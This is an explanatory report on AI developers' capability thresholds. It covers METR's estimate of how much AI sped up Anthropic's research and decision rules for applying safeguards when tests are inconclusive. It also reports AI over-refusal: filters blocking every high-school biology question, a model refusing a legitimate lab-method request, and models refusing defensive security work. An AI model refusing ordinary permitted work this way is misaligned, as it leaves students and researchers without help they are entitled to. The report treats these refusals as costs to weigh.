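Companies can measure their researchers' productivity sooner than they can measure a trend in finished models. Kwa (2026), of METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

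Even a correct productivity figure needs converting into a pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold, so they contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, efficiency gains have to come three times as fast for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to efficiency gains. In that model, tripling the pace of those gains takes about nine times the labour (3²).

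By the same arithmetic, the average fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview would make progress 1.5 times as fast, consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than double. A sevenfold gain would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain 2.2 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which would put the company above the threshold. But METR suspects that staff overestimated the gain from Mythos Preview, and another overestimate could account for the whole difference between 1.8 and 2.2. The conversion also ignores that new ideas tend to become harder to find, which would raise the productivity gain needed to sustain a doubled pace.

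### METR's assessment of the pace

METR's tests before each release used much less information than its later investigation inside the company. In September, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card that outside testing agreed with its own finding that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling caused by AI.

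In observations from September 23, METR (2026) called the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. One reason for caution is that METR had found Mythos 5.1 especially strong when it got clear, frequent feedback but still below expert level on tasks that needed research judgement.

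For its longer investigation, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier one |
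|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

This is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has become faster, but not enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. If the main interval is a rough guide to where the true figure lies, there is about a 40% chance that it is above 2. The choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval does not include. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide some of the improvement in newer models. All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on less well-defined research may be slower.

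The threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's policy appears to count the whole acceleration if automation is a plausible cause. In its system cards, however, the company looked for an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI has to account for a full doubling. With METR's figures, the company would be very close to the threshold on the first reading and further below it on the second.

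Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not resolve the disagreement, though it would let readers judge METR's reasoning.

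### A threshold met on expectation

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference in emphasis between Anthropic's public and private accounts in August. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had exceeded that figure. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. No published method comes close to distinguishing 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

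In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy has allowed it to do so since July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks, based on past progress, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

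A forecast avoids much of the delay in measuring a trend. Anthropic has acknowledged that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which gives the forecast some support.

But a forecast leaves more to the company's judgement than a measurement does. Anthropic could have expected a doubling months earlier, or waited for several more models before doing so, without contradicting any published score. It could make the next such verdict easier to check by publishing the index score it expects by a particular date, with an uncertainty interval, and later reporting how far off the forecast was.

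## Deciding when the test cannot tell

METR's estimate could not show whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. A developer with a result like this still has to choose its safeguards. Better evidence may arrive, but until then the developer risks either a false negative or a false positive, and it can compare the consequences of each.

### How likely a crossing has to be

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, FN the cost of a false negative and FP the cost of a false positive. If the developer withholds the safeguards, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × FN. If it applies them, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × FP. Applying them is the better choice when (1 − p) × FP is less than p × FN, which rearranges to

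p > FP/(FP + FN)

If a false negative would be 20 times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5%. The developer then has to be about 95% sure that the model is below the threshold before leaving the safeguards off. If the two errors were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%.

The ratio is hard to estimate. If a model above the threshold, released without safeguards, adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion, the expected cost of a false negative is $500 million. The ratio is 20 if unnecessary safeguards would cost $25 million in lost work and sales, but if they would cost $250 million, it is 2 and the cutoff rises to 33%. The cost of a false negative should include only the harm that safeguards would have prevented. If they would have prevented half the harm, a ratio of 20 becomes 10, and the cutoff is about 9%.

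A developer's ratio may be lower than the public's, because the developer loses the sales while other people would suffer most of the harm. If the company uses a ratio of 2 and the public would use 20, they will disagree about every model whose probability of being dangerous is between 5% and 33%, even if they read the test results the same way.

### What a clean result from a weak test is worth

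How much "no evidence of crossing" should lower the probability depends on how often the test would have produced such evidence if the model had crossed. Suppose the probability is 10% before testing. A weak test gives a warning for 30% of models that have crossed and 10% of models that have not. A result without a warning therefore has a 70% chance if the model has crossed and a 90% chance if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after such a result is

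(0.10 × 0.70)/(0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 8%

This is still above 5%, so the developer should apply the safeguards, as it should have before the test. The table compares this test with a strong one, which gives a warning for 95% of models that have crossed the threshold. The false warning rate stays at 10%. The last column shows the share of crossed models a test must catch for a clean result to bring the probability below the 1-in-21 cutoff.

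| Probability before testing | After a clean weak test | After a clean strong test | Share the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 20% | 16% | 1.4% | 82% |
| 50% | 44% | 5.3% | 96% |

As models approach a threshold, the starting probability that they have crossed it rises, and the test has to catch more of those that have. But models only just past the threshold are the hardest to catch, as in Bova, Di Stefano and Han's calculation.

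### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company's policy in May 2025 required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet found it to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on the main tests, and its result in the uplift trial came close to the mark Anthropic had set. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed the protections, and applied them without deciding whether it did.

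Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included filters for a narrow class of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying the model's very large files would take a thief long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protection, and said it might remove or adjust the new measures if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This makes a false positive less harmful, because it lasts only until better evidence arrives, whereas a developer cannot take back a stolen model. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026.

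Precaution is harder to sustain when the safeguards are more demanding. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company was able to adopt ASL-3 safeguards on that evidence, but found it too weak to persuade governments and other developers to act. It also cited a RAND report that calls the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

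The cost rule partly explains this. A filter may be worth applying at a probability of 5%, while a measure that costs a hundred times as much and prevents the same harm would need a far higher probability. But stricter measures are meant for more dangerous abilities, so a false negative would also do more harm. When a safeguard is expensive, it therefore makes more sense to recalculate the cutoff than to go back to waiting for proof.

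### Setting the alarm early

Google's alert thresholds address the risk that a model will cross a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a score of 80% corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the next assessment is three months away. A model with a true score of 74% today would reach the critical level by then. To catch it 95% of the time on a 100-item test, Google would have to set the alert at about 67%, which is 1.64 standard errors below 74%. With 530 items, it could set the alert at 71%.

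If scores started rising by 4 points a month, the alert threshold on the 100-item test would have to drop to 60%. Testing every month would let it return to 69%. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer inadequate.

An early alert produces many false positives. A model with a true score of 67% would set it off half the time, although it would reach only 73% before the next assessment. These false positives are acceptable if the alert leads to a closer look, which is much less disruptive than restricting the model. The calculation assumes that 80% is the right score for the critical level and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Google would need a wider margin to cover errors in either assumption.

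### Extra safeguards without a finding

In June 2026, Anthropic added protections for Claude Mythos 5 while formally finding that the model was below CB-2. The strongest evidence against that finding came from a planning exercise with six teams, in which two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time, so the result is suggestive at most. But Anthropic also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas".

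The company released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that pass advanced biology requests to a weaker model. It planned to give vetted users fuller access through Mythos 5. In September it kept the wider biological safeguards for Mythos 5.1, which it also placed below CB-2.

This follows the cost rule but leaves some of the risk uncovered. Anthropic kept its existing security for Mythos 5, and wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's biological abilities without the filters, for example by stealing it. The company also says that once it has suitable safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is sensible for misuse through its own products, where the filters apply, but less so for theft, because a thief would get the model without them.

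*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* objects that the thresholds favour a finding of "not crossed". A developer can find that a model has crossed CB-2 only with evidence that covers nearly the whole path to a weapon, and nobody can ethically test that path from end to end. One missing or uncertain part is enough to find that the model hasn't crossed it. The post says a developer can reason this way in good faith.

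Suppose a threat requires five abilities, and testers are sure that a model has four of them and think there is a 50% chance it has the fifth. The developer can truthfully report that nobody has shown that the model crossed the threshold, but the probability that it did is 50%, ten times the cutoff in the earlier example. When Anthropic chose filters for Mythos 5, it largely avoided the mistake of treating an unproven crossing as no crossing. The objection still applies to Anthropic's formal findings, and to any developer that adds safeguards only after formally finding that a model has crossed the threshold.

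The post's remedy is to tie extra protections to things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much they have to correct it. If the developer commits to those triggers before testing, it has to explain any decision not to add protection.

### What false alarms cost

When Fable 5 launched, its filters blocked almost all biology questions, as Anthropic had intended. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent study, tested the model on 120 ordinary academic questions. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 on virology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, but 15 out of 15 is enough to show that the filters blocked most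 high-school biology questions.

In August, an update cut these biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company defended the original filters by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The update helped professional biologists much less. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for biology research or drug development.

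More precise filters also lower the cutoff. If blocked requests were the only harm from a false positive, cutting them by 85% would raise a ratio of 20 to 133 and lower the cutoff from about 5% to 0.7%. The developer could then apply the filters to more models without knowing which side of the threshold each one is on.

When a model refuses a request, some researchers switch to another. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, but Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, all answered. A molecular biologist graded the best answers, from two of the open-weight models, at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question and one grader are not enough to rank the models, but the refusal did this user little harm. It would also do little to stop an attacker if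 the open-weight models were equally helpful with dangerous work, which the comparison did not test. Good alternatives can therefore reduce the harm from both errors, restricting a safe model and failing to restrict a dangerous one.

The evidence from security work comes from three models from 2024. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. Students who explained that they had permission got refusals nearly twice as often as those who didn't. These models predate the safeguards that developers now apply at their thresholds, so the study is better evidence of which legitimate requests get refused than of how often that happens today.

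Developers still accept false alarms in this area. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyber misuse because the model was more capable, knowing that this would block some harmless requests. It still allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The evidence on false alarms is a better argument for narrower filters and quick access for vetted users than for leaving safeguards off until a test proves that a model has crossed the threshold.

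### One level of protection or several

A developer that has only strict safeguards must either apply them or use none. Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold would cause 100 units of expected harm without safeguards. Moderate safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 60% of the harm, while strict ones cost 10 units and prevent 90%. The developer pays for the safeguards whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. The table gives the total expected cost of each choice.

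| Probability of crossing | No safeguards | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 8% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

Moderate safeguards are the best choice when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is between about 2% and 30%, a range that could easily include a model whose tests are inconclusive. If that option didn't exist, the best choice would be no safeguards up to about 11% and strict safeguards above that. Having a middle level also reduces the damage from a wrong verdict. If the model has crossed the threshold, the loss is 21 units greater with moderate safeguards than with strict ones, and 80 units greater with none.

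In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels below some of its critical ones. They cover significant but less severe risks, and Google applies safeguards in proportion to those risks. Unlike the critical levels, they do not require a safety case. Anthropic also varies protection by user, and vetted biologists can get access that the public cannot.

A single threshold makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the developer kept its promise. Each extra level needs its own trigger and test, and a developer could use the middle level to put off the strict one indefinitely. Several levels are still better if the developer fixes the triggers before testing and applies the higher level whenever the remaining probability that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds that level's cutoff.

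### Checking a threshold claim

Readers can use the following questions to check any published verdict. The questions depend on the verdict, because a test that misses abilities makes it too easy to call a model "below" the threshold, while a test that counts false successes makes it too easy to call the threshold "crossed".

| Check | If the developer says "below" | If the developer says "crossed" |
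|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Why would a model at the threshold score at least this much? | Why would a model below the threshold score less? |
| Items | Do they cover every route in the threat scenario? | Did the developer choose them before seeing the results? |
| Runs | If none succeeded, were there enough to rule out a success rate that matters? | Does the score use the average run or only the best one? |
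| Interval | Is all of it below the pass mark? | Is all of it above the pass mark? |
| Grader error | How many successful answers did the grader reject? | How many failed answers did it accept? |
| Elicitation range | Was the score still rising at the largest budget? | Could the attacker in the scenario use the same setup? |
| Top of the scale | Would a model at the threshold score clearly higher than this one? | Do models known to be below the threshold also score near the top? |
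| Result that would have changed the decision | What score would have led to stronger safeguards? | What score would have led to weaker ones? |

If the developer doesn't answer most of these questions, readers should treat the result like the weak test in the Bayes example and stay close to the probability they started with. The developer may answer the last question by saying it would have applied the same safeguards whatever the score. That can be a good decision, but the developer shouldn't then present the score as the reason for it.
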